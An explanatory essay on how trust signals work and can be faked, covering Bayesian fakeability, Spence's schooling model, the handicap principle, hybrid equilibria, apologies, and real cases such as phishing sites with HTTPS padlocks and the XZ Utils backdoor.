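# How signals of trustworthiness can be faked, and why intrinsic and extrinsic trust cues differ by degree

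## What a trust signal is and what it means to fake one

A trust signal is anything observable that people use as evidence of trustworthiness, such as a promise, a diploma, a safety certificate, a ten-year record of repaid loans, a steady look, or the explanation that a piece of software gives with its answer. Economists and biologists have studied these signals since the 1970s. A recurring problem in their work is that untrustworthy parties gain by showing the same signals as trustworthy ones, so a signal is stronger evidence the harder it is to fake. Research on trust in artificial intelligence has added a distinction between intrinsic cues, which come from how a party reaches its decisions, and extrinsic cues, which come from its behaviour, from tests or from the word of others, though the two differ by degree.

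The sender is the party whose trustworthiness is in question, and the receiver is the party deciding whether to rely on it. Both terms come from game-theoretic models of communication. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies them to the companies that build AI systems. In that setting, the sender may be a firm, a single developer or the system itself. The receivers include employees, competitors, customers and regulators, who can interpret the same press release very differently.

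### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that the receiver of a signal holds towards its sender. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes it, to a first approximation, as an attitude that leaves the truster open to betrayal. Trustworthiness is a property of the sender, who is trustworthy when able and disposed to do what others rely on them to do. People can easily trust someone untrustworthy or fail to trust someone trustworthy, so a swindler may have hundreds of clients while a careful accountant has none.

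In *Trust in Society*, Cook reports the political scientist Russell Hardin's complaint that much of the literature confuses trust with trustworthiness. On this view, public worry about "declining trust" is mostly worry about a shortage of trustworthiness. The confusion matters in practice because a campaign that raises trust without raising trustworthiness exposes more people to betrayal. A receiver wants warranted trust, which is trust caused by the sender's actual trustworthiness.

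Both notions usually concern a particular task. In the encyclopedia's example, you might trust a neighbour to water a plant but not to look after your daughter. Signals are also specific to a task. A clean driving licence is decent evidence about someone's driving but very little evidence about whether they repay loans.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it. Annette Baier tied trust to the goodwill of the trusted party, and Katherine Hawley tied it to a commitment that the trusted party has made. Karen Jones allows trust in agents, "natural or artificial", but not in mere machinery. The dispute matters less for the study of signals than it may seem, because someone who merely relies on a shelf also needs to know whether it will hold, and the shop that sells it has a reason to make it look sturdy.

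### Hidden qualities and visible signs

Honesty cannot be observed directly. In *Signals, cues and meaning*, Donath (2011) lists other qualities that can't be either, such as whether a person is happy, is clever, or will be a loyal friend. An observer has to infer such qualities from something perceivable that goes along with them.

In their 2001 chapter "Trust in Signs", the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta built a theory of trust on the gap between the hidden qualities that make a person trustworthy, which they called *krypta*, and the observable features from which others infer them, which they called *manifesta*. Beckert (2005), in *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*, gives honesty and good nature as examples of krypta, and age, skin color, clothing, body language, turns of phrase, investments, and corporate logos as examples of manifesta.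 Being honest is therefore never enough to earn trust, because a person must also look honest to whoever is deciding whether to trust them, at the time of that decision.

The receiver then faces two problems. The primary problem of trust is whether the other person will do what the receiver needs. The receiver can judge this only by reading signs, so the secondary problem is whether to believe those signs. Cook notes that Bacharach and Gambetta regard the secondary problem as the central one.

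The payoffs in a simple trust game show why signs of trustworthiness are suspect. In the version that Beckert adapts from the economist Partha Dasgupta, both players get 0 if the receiver refuses to trust. If the receiver trusts and the sender behaves well, each gets 1. If the sender abuses the trust, the receiver loses 1 and the sender gets 2. The receiver has reason to hesitate, since trusting could bring either 1 or −1. Being trusted benefits the sender either way, so every sender wants the receiver's trust, whatever they intend to do with it. Beckert concludes that the sender really makes the first move, by trying to appear trustworthy before the receiver decides whether to trust.

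A sign can mislead either because it was never linked to the hidden quality, as with most prejudices about accents and faces, or because someone exploits a real link. An untrustworthy sender who displays a signal associated with trustworthy ones is a mimic. Hiding a bad sign has the same effect as showing a good one, so a used-car dealer who removes a crash from the service history is mimicking a dealer whose car never crashed. Reputation allows another kind of mimicry, because a good record helps only if the receiver can recognise the sender as its owner. A bank may know that a ship owner pays his debts but not know whether the voice on the telephone is his.

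Some manifesta are signals in the strict sense, meaning that the sender displays them to change what the receiver believes. Others are traits that merely inform, such as a regional accent, which reveals where a speaker grew up even if the speaker has never thought about it. A trait can become a signal, because a person who learns what strangers infer from the accent can begin to exaggerate it. Rosenstock makes a similar point about companies, which can't choose which of their outputs carry ethically relevant information, since others may interpret any visible action. Traits can also be copied. Artiga and Paternotte (2023) point out in *Deception as Mimicry* that a stick insect copies a twig, which doesn't communicate anything. The broad definition of a trust signal, which includes both purposeful displays and informative traits, is therefore the useful one for asking what a mimic can exploit.

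### Fakeability as a probability

Fakeability is how easily a sender can display a signal convincingly when what it is taken to show is false. Rosenstock asks, "How difficult is it to 'successfully' send the signal without performing the associated action?" A forged certificate that the receiver spots at once has not been sent successfully, so a signal that attracts many clumsy forgeries may still be a good one. The "associated action" is whatever the receiver takes the signal to stand for. For a published set of AI ethics principles, it is ethical conduct. Publishing the principles requires almost none of it, which is why Rosenstock denies that such statements can signal ethical intent on their own.

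Difficulty is hard to measure, but its result can be put as a number: the share of untrustworthy senders who display the signal convincingly. Call this share $f$. Let $t$ be the share of trustworthy senders who display the signal, and $p$ the share of all senders who are trustworthy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a sender who shows the signal is trustworthy:

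$$P(\text{trustworthy} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 senders are trustworthy, and 95% of those 600, or 570, show the signal. If 5% of the 400 untrustworthy senders also show it, there are 20 mimics, and about 97% of the senders showing the signal (570 of 590) are trustworthy. If 40% of the untrustworthy senders show it, there are 160 mimics and that share falls to 78%. At 90%, there are 360 mimics and the share falls to 61%, barely above the 60% the receiver could have assumed without checking for the signal.

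| Untrustworthy senders who show the signal ($f$) | Ratio $t/f$ | Chance of trustworthiness if the signal is present | Chance of trustworthiness if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 97% | 7% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 78% | 11% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 61% | 43% |

In all three rows, 95% of trustworthy senders show the signal. Knowing that nearly every reliable firm has a certificate isn't enough to conclude that the certificate means something, because that gives only $t$ and not $f$. The odds that a sender is trustworthy start at $p/(1-p)$, which is 1.5 to 1 in the example, and observing the signal multiplies them by $t/f$, so only this ratio matters. A much rarer signal, which 19% of trustworthy senders and 1% of untrustworthy ones show, has the same ratio of 19 and yields the same 97%. But the absence of the rare signal is less informative. A sender who does not show it is still trustworthy with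 a probability of about 55%, so refusing everyone without it would turn away many honest people.

The starting share $p$ also matters, so a signal that is good enough among colleagues can be far too weak among strangers. If only 10% of senders were trustworthy, a sender who showed the best signal in the table would have a 68% probability of being trustworthy, instead of 97%.

Whether 78% is high enough to justify trust depends on how much the receiver could lose or gain. Przepiorka and Diekmann's *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* derives the share of trustworthy senders above which a receiver should trust. For a single encounter, this threshold is the loss from betrayal divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from well-placed trust. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 75%. A receiver who would turn away an unknown sender at 60% should then accept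 one who shows the signal if $f$ is 5% or 40%, but should ignore the signal if $f$ is 90%. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold rises to 80%, and the signal no longer justifies trust when $f$ is 40%, although it carries the same information.

A signal of trustworthiness adds little when most people are already trustworthy. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran laboratory experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland in which some senders expected further dealings with the receiver and others had an immediate incentive to cheat. The researchers let senders spend money on a signal and expected this to raise trust. Overall trust did not rise, and under some conditions it fell. Their explanation is that many of the senders with an incentive to cheat, whom their model had counted as untrustworthy, behaved decently anyway for unselfish reasons.

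### Why the share of mimics is hard to pin down

The value of $f$ depends on how much mimics stand to gain and how carefully receivers check, as well as on the signal itself. Anyone can buy a clerical collar, but most people wearing one are clergy, since there is seldom much to gain from pretending. If banks began lending to anyone in a collar, many other people would start wearing one.

*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models how mimicry and efforts to detect it depend on each other. As a simplified example, suppose a check costs $1, catches half of the mimics it is used on, and saves $100 for each one caught. Checking then pays once mimics make up more than 2% of the senders who show the signal. Receivers stop checking when mimicry falls below that level, which lets it grow, and they start again when it rises above 2%, which makes it shrink. The calculation doesn't include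 the mimic's own gain. This fits the paper's main result, that the equilibrium rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics and not on the mimics' preferences. If detection is moderately accurate, mimicry may be quite rare even when the stakes are as high as in genocide.

Beckert doubts that receivers can make such calculations. He argues that krypta and manifesta are less closely linked than Bacharach and Gambetta's account requires. Modern markets produce more kinds of signal than anyone can interpret. Senders know what signals are worth and invest in them, and dishonest senders sometimes invest more. Receivers know this too and grow suspicious. Beckert quotes the sociologist Erving Goffman on the player who thinks he has found indicators that "can't be faked", then reflects that his opponent would like him to think so. For Beckert, trust in these conditions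 works as a tranquilizer, letting people act despite uncertainty they cannot calculate.

This seems right as a description of how people feel when they buy a used car, but it is weaker as an objection to the probabilistic account. A loose tie between quality and sign is a ratio $t/f$ close to 1, and the account already implies that such a signal deserves little weight. Beckert concedes that Bacharach and Gambetta do not assume a strict correlation, and that its strength is ultimately an empirical question. Receivers rarely know $f$ to the nearest ten percentage points, but they can often tell 5% from 90%, which in the example is the difference between strong evidence and almost none.

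### False signals without deceivers

Bacharach and Gambetta mostly had deliberate impostors in mind, but $f$ includes every untrustworthy sender who shows the signal, whether or not they intend to deceive. An engineer who sincerely but wrongly believes that a bridge is sound gives the same assurance as one who is lying.

Biology supplies cases in which no intention is possible. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* flash in the pattern of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the *Photinus* males that arrive. Artiga and Paternotte define deception of this kind by its function. A trait deceives when it is a partial copy of some model and has the function of producing in the receiver the state that the model would have produced, but with false content. The firefly needs no idea of what a male *Photinus* believes. Its ancestors ate well because of the pattern, and the pattern spread. (The mistaken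 engineer is not a deceiver by this definition, since the assurance has no such function. It is still false.)

Firms can also come to send misleading signals without anyone intending to mislead. Rosenstock describes two ways signals acquire meaning. Senders may choose them strategically, or better-rewarded practices may spread while the others die out. As an example of the second, suppose a hundred companies each write their privacy policy in their own style, and customers prefer the ones that sound warm. Those companies grow, and newcomers copy their wording. After some years the warm wording is everywhere, including at firms that handle data badly.

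Rosenstock insists on this for a practical reason. If every misleading signal implied a dishonest sender, questioning a signal would mean accusing someone, and people would question signals less often than they should. The difference between a liar and an honest but mistaken sender does matter for remedies, because a penalty for lying may deter a liar but not someone who does not know they are misleading anyone.

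## What stops untrustworthy senders from copying a signal

A signal stays informative as long as most untrustworthy senders either cannot display it or would lose by doing so. Economists and biologists have worked out several ways this can happen, including a penalty for lying.

### Schooling as a signal of ability

The standard example in economics is Michael Spence's 1973 model of a job market. Employers in the model can observe how much schooling an applicant has, but not how productive the applicant will be. Some workers will produce 1 unit of output and others 2. Spence assumed that schooling makes nobody more productive, so its only use is as a signal. An amount $y$ of schooling costs a less productive worker $y$ in effort and money, but costs a more productive worker, who learns more easily, only $y/2$.

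Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Schooling beyond $y^*$ earns nothing extra and schooling short of it earns nothing at all, so every worker chooses either none or exactly $y^*$. A less productive worker gets 1 by staying out of school and $2-y^*$ by attending. A more productive worker gets 1 or $2-y^*/2$. Only the more productive workers attend if

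$$2-y^* < 1 < 2-\frac{y^*}{2}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad 1 < y^* < 2.$$

| Schooling required ($y^*$) | Less productive worker's net pay with schooling | More productive worker's net pay with schooling | Who attends, given that everyone can get 1 without schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more productive |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Nobody |

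When the requirement is 1.5, employers are right to expect educated applicants to be more productive. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the signal distinguishes the types of sender. When the requirement is 0.5, everyone has a diploma, so a diploma is no evidence of productivity and employers will soon stop paying extra for it. If an outcome in which all types behave alike is stable, it is called a pooling equilibrium, and the signal carries no information.

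Schooling separates the two groups only because of its differential cost, the amount by which it costs a less productive worker more. If schooling cost everyone $y$, the requirement would have to be above 1 to keep the less productive out and below 1 to bring the others in, which is impossible. Making school more expensive for everyone wouldn't help. Doubling both groups' costs, to $2y$ and $y$, only moves the range of requirements that separate them from between 1 and 2 to between 0.5 and 1.

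Separating workers by schooling can also leave everyone worse off. With a schooling requirement of 1.5, the more productive workers net 1.25 and the others 1. Without schooling, employers would pay everyone the average of 1.5 if half the workers were of each type. A requirement of 1.01 would avoid much of this waste, because it separates the workers just as well as one of 1.99.

### The handicap principle

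In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a related idea to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail. He argued that they lower a male's chances of survival, and that this is their function, because the burden shows females his genetic quality (Penn and Számadó, 2019, *The Handicap Principle*). Zahavi later generalised the idea to all signals, arguing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly" (quoted in Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2023, *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*). Early critics found this illogical, since natural selection should favour a trait despite its costs, not because of them.

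Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, persuaded many of the critics with a mathematical model. Each male has a quality that females cannot see, and he chooses a level of display from which they judge it. Displaying more lowers his fitness, while a better assessment raises it. Grafen's crucial condition is that the fitness lost by displaying a little more, relative to the fitness gained from a slightly better assessment, is smaller for better males. He proved that a stable outcome then exists in which better males display more and females judge them correctly.

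He also proved the converse, that any stable signal of this kind must be honest, harmful to the male that gives it, and more harmful to worse males. Females would ignore a display unrelated to quality. If they do respond to it, every male would gain by displaying a little more unless the extra display harmed him at least as much as the better assessment helped him. Better males still stop at a higher level than worse ones, so the extra display must harm them less.

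One of Grafen's examples uses the fitness function

$$w = p^{\,r} q^{\,a},$$

where $q$ is a male's chance of survival at the minimum display level of 1, and $r$ measures how strongly females prefer the males they rate highly. Raising the display from 1 to 2 cuts the survival chance of a male with $q=0.8$ from 80% to 64%, a loss of a fifth. It cuts that of a male with $q=0.3$ from 30% to 9%, a loss of 70%.

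Displays can become extravagant because each male must display enough that the male just below him would not benefit from copying him. If the worst male has a quality of 0.2 and $r$ is 3, Grafen's solution has a male of quality 0.8 displaying at a level of about 6.9. This reduces his chance of survival to about 21%, hardly more than the 20% of the worst male, who displays at the minimum. He is still far better off, because if he survives he gets 64 times as many mates as the worst male. Comparing males' survival rates is therefore a poor test of whether displays reduce survival, since the males with the biggest displays may survive as well as the others because they were stronger to begin with.

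### Honest signals that cost nothing

Signals can be honest without handicapping the sender, even when the interests of sender and receiver conflict. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom showed this with constructed examples in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001), so Grafen's conclusion that any trait which signals quality must be a handicap was too strong.

A small change to Spence's model gives the same result. Suppose schooling costs the more productive workers nothing and still costs the others $y$. Any schooling requirement above 1 then separates the two groups, even if the more productive workers enjoy school so much that attending is a benefit in itself. The less productive workers stay away because attending would be costly for them, so nobody actually bears a cost.

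Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved this for a broad class of models. In their setting a sender of quality $q$ uses a signal to ask for an amount $z$ of something the receiver owns, as a chick begs for food. The receiver does best to give the amount $\hat z$, which depends on the sender's quality. The sender gets a benefit $B$ from what it receives, and the act of signalling changes its fitness by a further amount $T$, which they call the trade-off function. They showed that honesty is stable whenever $T$ has the form

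$$T(q,z) = D(q) - B'(\hat z)(z-\hat z) - \left(\tfrac12 B''(\hat z)+\varepsilon\right)(z-\hat z)^2 + \dots$$

with $\varepsilon$ greater than 0. If we also expand $B$ around $\hat z$ and add the two, most of the terms cancel, and the sender's fitness near $\hat z$ is approximately

$$B(\hat z) + D(q) - \varepsilon\,(z-\hat z)^2.$$

The last term is a penalty that grows the further the sender's request is from $\hat z$, so asking for exactly $\hat z$ is best. $D(q)$ is what an honest sender gains or loses by signalling, and it can be negative (a costly signal), zero or positive. It depends on the sender's quality, which the sender cannot change, so it does not affect what the sender asks for. The formula covers only small exaggerations, because whether a large one would benefit the sender depends on the terms left out.

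On this analysis, the costs in Grafen's model came from two additional assumptions: that more display always costs more, and that the worst males send no signal and bear no cost. Field evidence also fits poorly with the claim that signals must be wasteful. Számadó and colleagues cite studies which found that begging calls were much less costly than biologists had assumed, and that peacocks with longer trains took off faster than those with shorter ones.

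*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes an experiment with human participants that tested the two explanations against each other. Számadó and colleagues varied the cost of honest signals and, separately, whether low-quality and high-quality senders faced different trade-offs. They report that people signalled honestly in every treatment where the trade-offs differed, whether honest signals were costly, free or profitable.

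Számadó, Zachar and Penn conclude that biologists should abandon the handicap idea. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, defend a narrower version of it. They drop the general principle that honest signals must be costly, but maintain that a signal can be honest if it is costly, and costlier for senders whom the receiver would want to turn away. The cost to honest senders depends on the shape of the cost curve. If the cost jumps where a signal becomes an exaggeration, honest senders can bear no cost, but if it rises smoothly, every sender bears some. They regard the difference between these cases as one of degree.

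They also describe a case in which signalling has the same downside for everyone but the benefits differ. Suppose begging attracts predators and is equally dangerous for every chick in a nest. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a full one, so begging can be worth the risk for the hungry chick but not for the full one.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what to call a handicap and how often animals give something up to signal honestly. Both sides agree that lying must do would-be liars more harm than good. What an honest sender gives up is therefore weak evidence on its own. A $10 million head office shows that a firm had $10 million, but a successful fraudster may have that much too. The building would be better evidence if only a firm that kept its customers for many years could earn the money back.

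### Signals that a mimic cannot produce

Some signals seem to need no penalty or differential cost to deter fakers, because a sender without the quality cannot produce them. Biologists call such a signal an index. For example, a gazelle that has noticed a predator sometimes stots, leaping high into the air with stiff legs. If the height of the leap depends on leg strength, a weak gazelle cannot leap as high as a strong one, however much it would benefit from convincing the predator that a chase would fail.

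An index's reliability doesn't depend on its cost. Grafen compares this kind of display to a race, where athletes are much easier to judge than in the dressing room. A slow runner cannot match a fast runner's time, whether the race is exhausting or easy. An index can also rest on logic. For example, decrypting a message shows that someone has the key or some other way to break the code.

It is often hard to tell whether a signal is an index. Grafen used leaping antelopes to illustrate a handicap. He suggested that a less athletic antelope could also leap high but would be foolish to, because leaping slows its escape and the lion may attack anyway. He offered this as a coherent possibility that only fieldwork could confirm. Chisausky and colleagues doubt that biologists can clearly separate signals that cannot be faked from signals that could be faked but would harm the faker more than help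 it.

By contrast, nothing about being harmless prevents a frog from growing the bright colours of a poisonous one. Predators learn or evolve to avoid those colours, so a harmless species that has them is protected without being poisonous. Számadó, Zachar and Penn expect this kind of copying when honest and dishonest senders face the same trade-off. For example, an edible butterfly will produce the same wing pattern as a toxic one if it can do so on the same terms.

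Warning colours can still be informative. In Grafen's explanation, bright colours expose an animal to other predators that do not avoid it, and they work as a warning if poisonous species happen, on average, to lose less from that exposure than harmless ones do. This isn't guaranteed, and where harmless species lose less, warning colours don't evolve. A safety logo that any manufacturer can print is like the frog's skin, while loading a shelf to its rated weight in front of the buyer is closer to the gazelle's leap.

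### Partly honest signals

Some stable outcomes fall between fully separating and fully pooling. Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, argued that a signal can remain partly honest at low cost, and that this is at least as plausible an explanation of honest communication as costly signalling.

The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the Sir Philip Sidney game to illustrate the handicap principle. A child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. It can beg, which lowers its own chance of survival, or stay silent. The parent then decides whether to give it food. Because the two are related, each benefits somewhat when the other does well.

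Suppose food is worth 0.8 to a needy child and 0.4 to a healthy one, giving it away lowers the parent's welfare by 0.3, and parent and child each value the other's welfare half as much as their own. The parent gains by feeding a needy child, since half of 0.8 is more than 0.3, but loses by feeding a healthy one. After subtracting half of the parent's loss, a healthy child would still gain 0.25 from being fed, and a needy child would gain 0.65. If begging lowers a child's welfare by an amount between these two gains, needy children beg, healthy ones stay silent, and the signal is fully honest.

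Now suppose begging lowers a child's payoff by only 0.1 and a quarter of all children are needy. If parents always fed begging children, every healthy child would beg too, and parents would do better to stop responding. The stable outcome is a mixture in which all needy children beg, a third of healthy children beg, and parents feed a begging child 40% of the time. Out of 100 children, 25 needy and 25 healthy ones beg, so a begging child has a 50% chance of being needy, compared with 25% for children overall. At 50%, feeding a begging child and refusing it are equally good for the parent. A healthy child that begs has a 40% chance of gaining 0.25, so its expected gain of 0.1 equals its loss from begging. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, call this kind of outcome a hybrid equilibrium.

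Kane and Zollman tested whether evolution is more likely to reach fully honest signalling or the hybrid equilibrium. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which fully honest signalling is stable, and simulated evolution from 1,000 random starting populations in each. In almost half of the versions, very few starting populations ended up signalling honestly. The hybrid equilibrium evolved much more readily in a comparable set of games whose signals reduced the sender's fitness less. Kane and Zollman then let the child choose between two signals, one of which reduced its fitness more than the other, so that both outcomes were possible in the same game. The hybrid equilibrium was more likely in the vast majority of cases. Full honesty was more likely only when both signals reduced fitness very little.

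In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner found a similar pattern in Spence's model. Full separation of the workers is unlikely to emerge when behaviour evolves or adapts over time, but partly informative mixtures play an important role.

These results depend on simplified models. Kane and Zollman's simulations leave out mutation and chance, and allow only two states of need. Some populations may also do without signals. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, artificial agents that learned the Sir Philip Sidney game by trial and error often settled on giving the food without waiting for a signal, if the costs and benefits were within a certain range.

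Judging by the models, some mimicry seems to be normal in a working system of signals. Grafen reached a similar view by a different argument. Some males, he pointed out, can display easily for reasons unrelated to their quality, just as a weak student with rich parents can buy enough tutoring to get a diploma. He said such cheats impose "a kind of tax on the meaning of the signal", which receivers can tolerate if it is low enough.

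### Punishment and repeated dealings

Other members of a group can deter lying by punishing it. Chisausky and colleagues give the example of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, whose facial spots are more broken up in better fighters. The markings probably take almost no resources to grow, but a weak wasp with a strong wasp's markings suffers much more aggression from other wasps. As long as no wasp cheats, none receives this extra aggression, so honest wasps can signal without penalty. Laws against false advertising work the same way.

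Punishment doesn't always need a separate enforcer. Rich and Zollman (2015), in *Honesty through repeated interactions*, showed that the cost of lying can arise from repeated dealings themselves. One way for a receiver to punish a liar is to ignore the liar's signals from then on. Suppose a lie brings a one-time gain $g$, and being believed is worth $v$ in each later encounter. If the probability of another encounter is always $n$, the expected number of future encounters is $n/(1-n)$, and a lie that is sure to come out does not pay if

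$$g < v\,\frac{n}{1-n}.$$

When $n$ is 95%, the sender can expect 19 more encounters, so lying is worthwhile only if it gains the sender more than 19 times the value of being believed in one encounter. When $n$ is 50%, the sender can expect only one more, so a fairly small gain is enough to make lying worthwhile. The sender loses the value of these future encounters only if the receiver discovers the lie. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the expected loss is a tenth of what it would be if discovery were certain.

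A signal can stay honest because senders differ in how much they care about future dealings. Przepiorka and Diekmann based their experiments on Eric Posner's theory that many seemingly irrational customs exist because they help people tell long-term partners from those who want a quick gain. An expense can be worthwhile for someone who expects years of cooperation but not for someone who plans to cheat next week.

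### Apologies that are costly or hard to fake

An apology is a signal of future trustworthiness from someone who has just behaved badly. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, used a model of apology to ask how guilt could have evolved. In the model, players repeatedly face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. After each round, the game continues with probability $n$. Players sometimes defect by mistake.

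If players stop cooperating for good as soon as their partner defects, a single mistake ends the partnership. "Guilt-prone" players avoid this by apologising after a mistake and forgiving a partner who apologises. "Fakers", who always defect and apologise every time, can exploit this forgiveness. Rosenstock and O'Connor consider two defences. The first is that guilt may be hard to fake, so a faker's apology convinces the partner only with some probability $p$. The second is that apologising may require a sacrifice. A guilt-prone player can expect many rounds of cooperation in return, while a faker gets only one more chance to exploit the partner before having to make the sacrifice again.

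A simplified calculation shows how the two defences can replace each other. Assume that nobody makes mistakes, that an unconvincing apology costs a faker the partner's cooperation for one round, and that each apology has a cost $d$. A guilt-prone player with a guilt-prone partner gets 2 per round. A faker with the same partner gets 3 in the first round and $1+2p$ on average in each later one, minus $d$ each time. Over the whole game, the faker does worse if

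$$d > 1 - 2n(1-p).$$

| Chance that a fake apology convinces ($p$) | Cost per apology that keeps fakers out, if $n$ is 95% |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 1 |
| 80% | More than 0.62 |
| 60% | More than 0.24 |
| 40% | Any cost, even zero |

The cost must not be too high either, or sincere players will stop apologising. An apology that saves a partnership is worth 1 point in every future round, or 19 points on average if $n$ is 95%. Sincere players then gain much more from apologising than the cost needed to deter fakers. If $n$ is 50%, the apology is worth only 1 point on average, and when fakes are always convincing, a cost that deters fakers also deters sincere players.

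This agrees with Rosenstock and O'Connor's full model, in which guilty apology is more likely to evolve when players interact for a long time, apologies have a low or moderate cost, and guilt is hard to fake. Even under these conditions, a population in which everyone always defects is also stable. The model also assumes that players who apologise are the same ones who forgive, and does not explain how the two habits came to go together.

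### Past generosity as a sign of trustworthiness

A record of past behaviour can be hard to fake because people created it before they knew anyone would judge them by it. In a trust game experiment by the economist Nick Feltovich, letting investors see an earlier decision by their partner substantially increased cooperation, while a message from the partner had little effect.

Generosity is a useful record of this kind because generous people also tend to be trustworthy, as Gambetta and Przepiorka note in *Natural and strategic generosity as signals of trustworthiness*. In *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Székely (2014) studied what people do when they discover that others will judge them by such a record. Participants first played a dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to divide a sum of money with another. They did not know that a trust game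 would follow, or that the people deciding whether to trust them would first receive somewhat inaccurate information about how generous they had been.

The experimenters then told them this and offered them a second dictator game before the trust game. The trusters would see the second choice accurately, along with the report of the first. The first gift had been an unintentional sign, but the second could be a deliberate signal.

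Most of those who had been very generous the first time did not play again, and neither did most of those who had been miserly. The people in between were the most likely to play again, many of them to avoid being confused with the miserly. This pattern fits the theory of countersignalling, in which senders of the highest quality skip a signal that middling senders use, because other evidence already shows their quality. The miserly had less to gain from a second gift than a simple model of mimicry would suggest, since trusters would see it alongside a report of the first. A truster who took the lack of a second gift as a bad sign, without considering the first, would therefore have turned away some of the most trustworthy people in the experiment.

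## How trust signals are faked, and what happens when faking becomes cheaper

Punishing fakers, or making a signal harder for them to produce than for honest people, protects it against only some kinds of copying. For example, a law against forged diplomas doesn't stop a college from selling real ones to people who never attended.

### Six ways to fake a signal

The most direct way to fake a trust signal is to forge it, copying it without the issuer's consent. Teenagers in the United States do this when they buy alcohol with a fake driver's licence. Forgery fails if the receiver can check the copy against a record the forger doesn't control, such as the licensing office's register.

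A mimic can also buy the signal from someone who can produce it and doesn't care whether it is true. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Cure Encapsulations, a seller of weight-loss pills, of paying a website to post favourable reviews of the pills on Amazon. Some security seals on shopping websites are also for sale.

Other mimics use a channel that people already trust. Phishing sites, which imitate the login page of a bank or shop to collect passwords, are often hidden inside the hacked website of an honest business, so visitors see the address of a real company. NetSec.news' *Rise in HTTPS Phishing Websites Detected* reports that about half of phishing sites are on hacked websites. Rosenstock describes a similar risk with AI developers, who may publish claims about their products through academic or government channels. Readers expect these channels to inform them and may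 forget that the developer has something to sell.

Someone can earn a good reputation in order to exploit it once. In 2021, a programmer using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a free data-compression tool installed on many servers. Jia Tan became one of its maintainers and in early 2024 released versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. The two years of good work were real, so inspecting the record would not have exposed a forgery. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter someone who can gain more from one betrayal than from staying honest.

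People can also mislead by disclosing only favourable truths. Tobacco companies stressed the remaining scientific doubts about the harm from smoking and left out the evidence for it. Rosenstock explains that this works because listeners normally assume a speaker presents reasons for and against in proportion to the evidence. A company exploits the same assumption when it advertises a product's good score on one measure and omits a bad score on a related one. Few people call this deception, so penalties for lying rarely cover it.

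Finally, a mimic can stretch a vague term little by little. Rosenstock notes that if a shop sells 2 kg of rice as 5 kg, customers stop trusting the shop but still trust kilograms. Vaguer units, such as a "bar" of chocolate, are easier to stretch. In 2016, the maker of Toblerone widened the gaps between the peaks in some of its British bars, reducing the 400-gram bar to 360 grams. The printed weight was correct, and the product was still a bar. Once buyers get used to a smaller bar, the maker can shrink it again, without the word "bar" ever becoming so misleading that people stop relying on it.

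### The browser padlock

Phishing sites usually combine several of these methods. They forge a bank's logo, some use a hacked business's web address, and for years they could also display a padlock beside the address. Browsers showed the padlock on sites that used HTTPS, a protocol that encrypts traffic between the visitor and the site. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a file that ties an encryption key to a web address. The padlock meant that outsiders could not easily read or alter the traffic. It was not evidence that the site's owner was honest, since a thief can also receive a stolen password over an encrypted connection.

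Most people overestimate what a website's padlock shows. In a survey by the security company PhishLabs, reported by NetSec.news, 80% of consumers believed that a green padlock and an address starting with HTTPS meant a site was secure, legitimate or both.

Certificates used to cost money, which made HTTPS expensive for criminals, according to Trend Micro's *HTTPS Protocol Now Used in 58% of Phishing Websites*. Several services then began giving certificates away. The table shows what followed, with figures up to 2018 from Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* and the last figure from Anderson's *74% of Phishing Sites Now Use HTTPS*.

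| Period | Share of detected phishing sites using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2016 | About 5% |
| Late 2017 | About 25% |
| First quarter of 2018 | 35% |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 49% |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 74% |

The rise was interrupted once. The *4th Quarter 2018 Phishing Activity Trends Summary* from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, recorded the first fall in the number of phishing attacks using HTTPS.

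When certificates cost money, the price probably discouraged phishing sites from getting the padlock, though no one had intended that. An honest shop could spread the price over a year of sales, but browsers may block a phishing site within days. Free certificates removed that difference and made encryption nearly universal. Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* cites Google's figure that HTTPS now covers over 95% of the pages Chrome loads on Windows.

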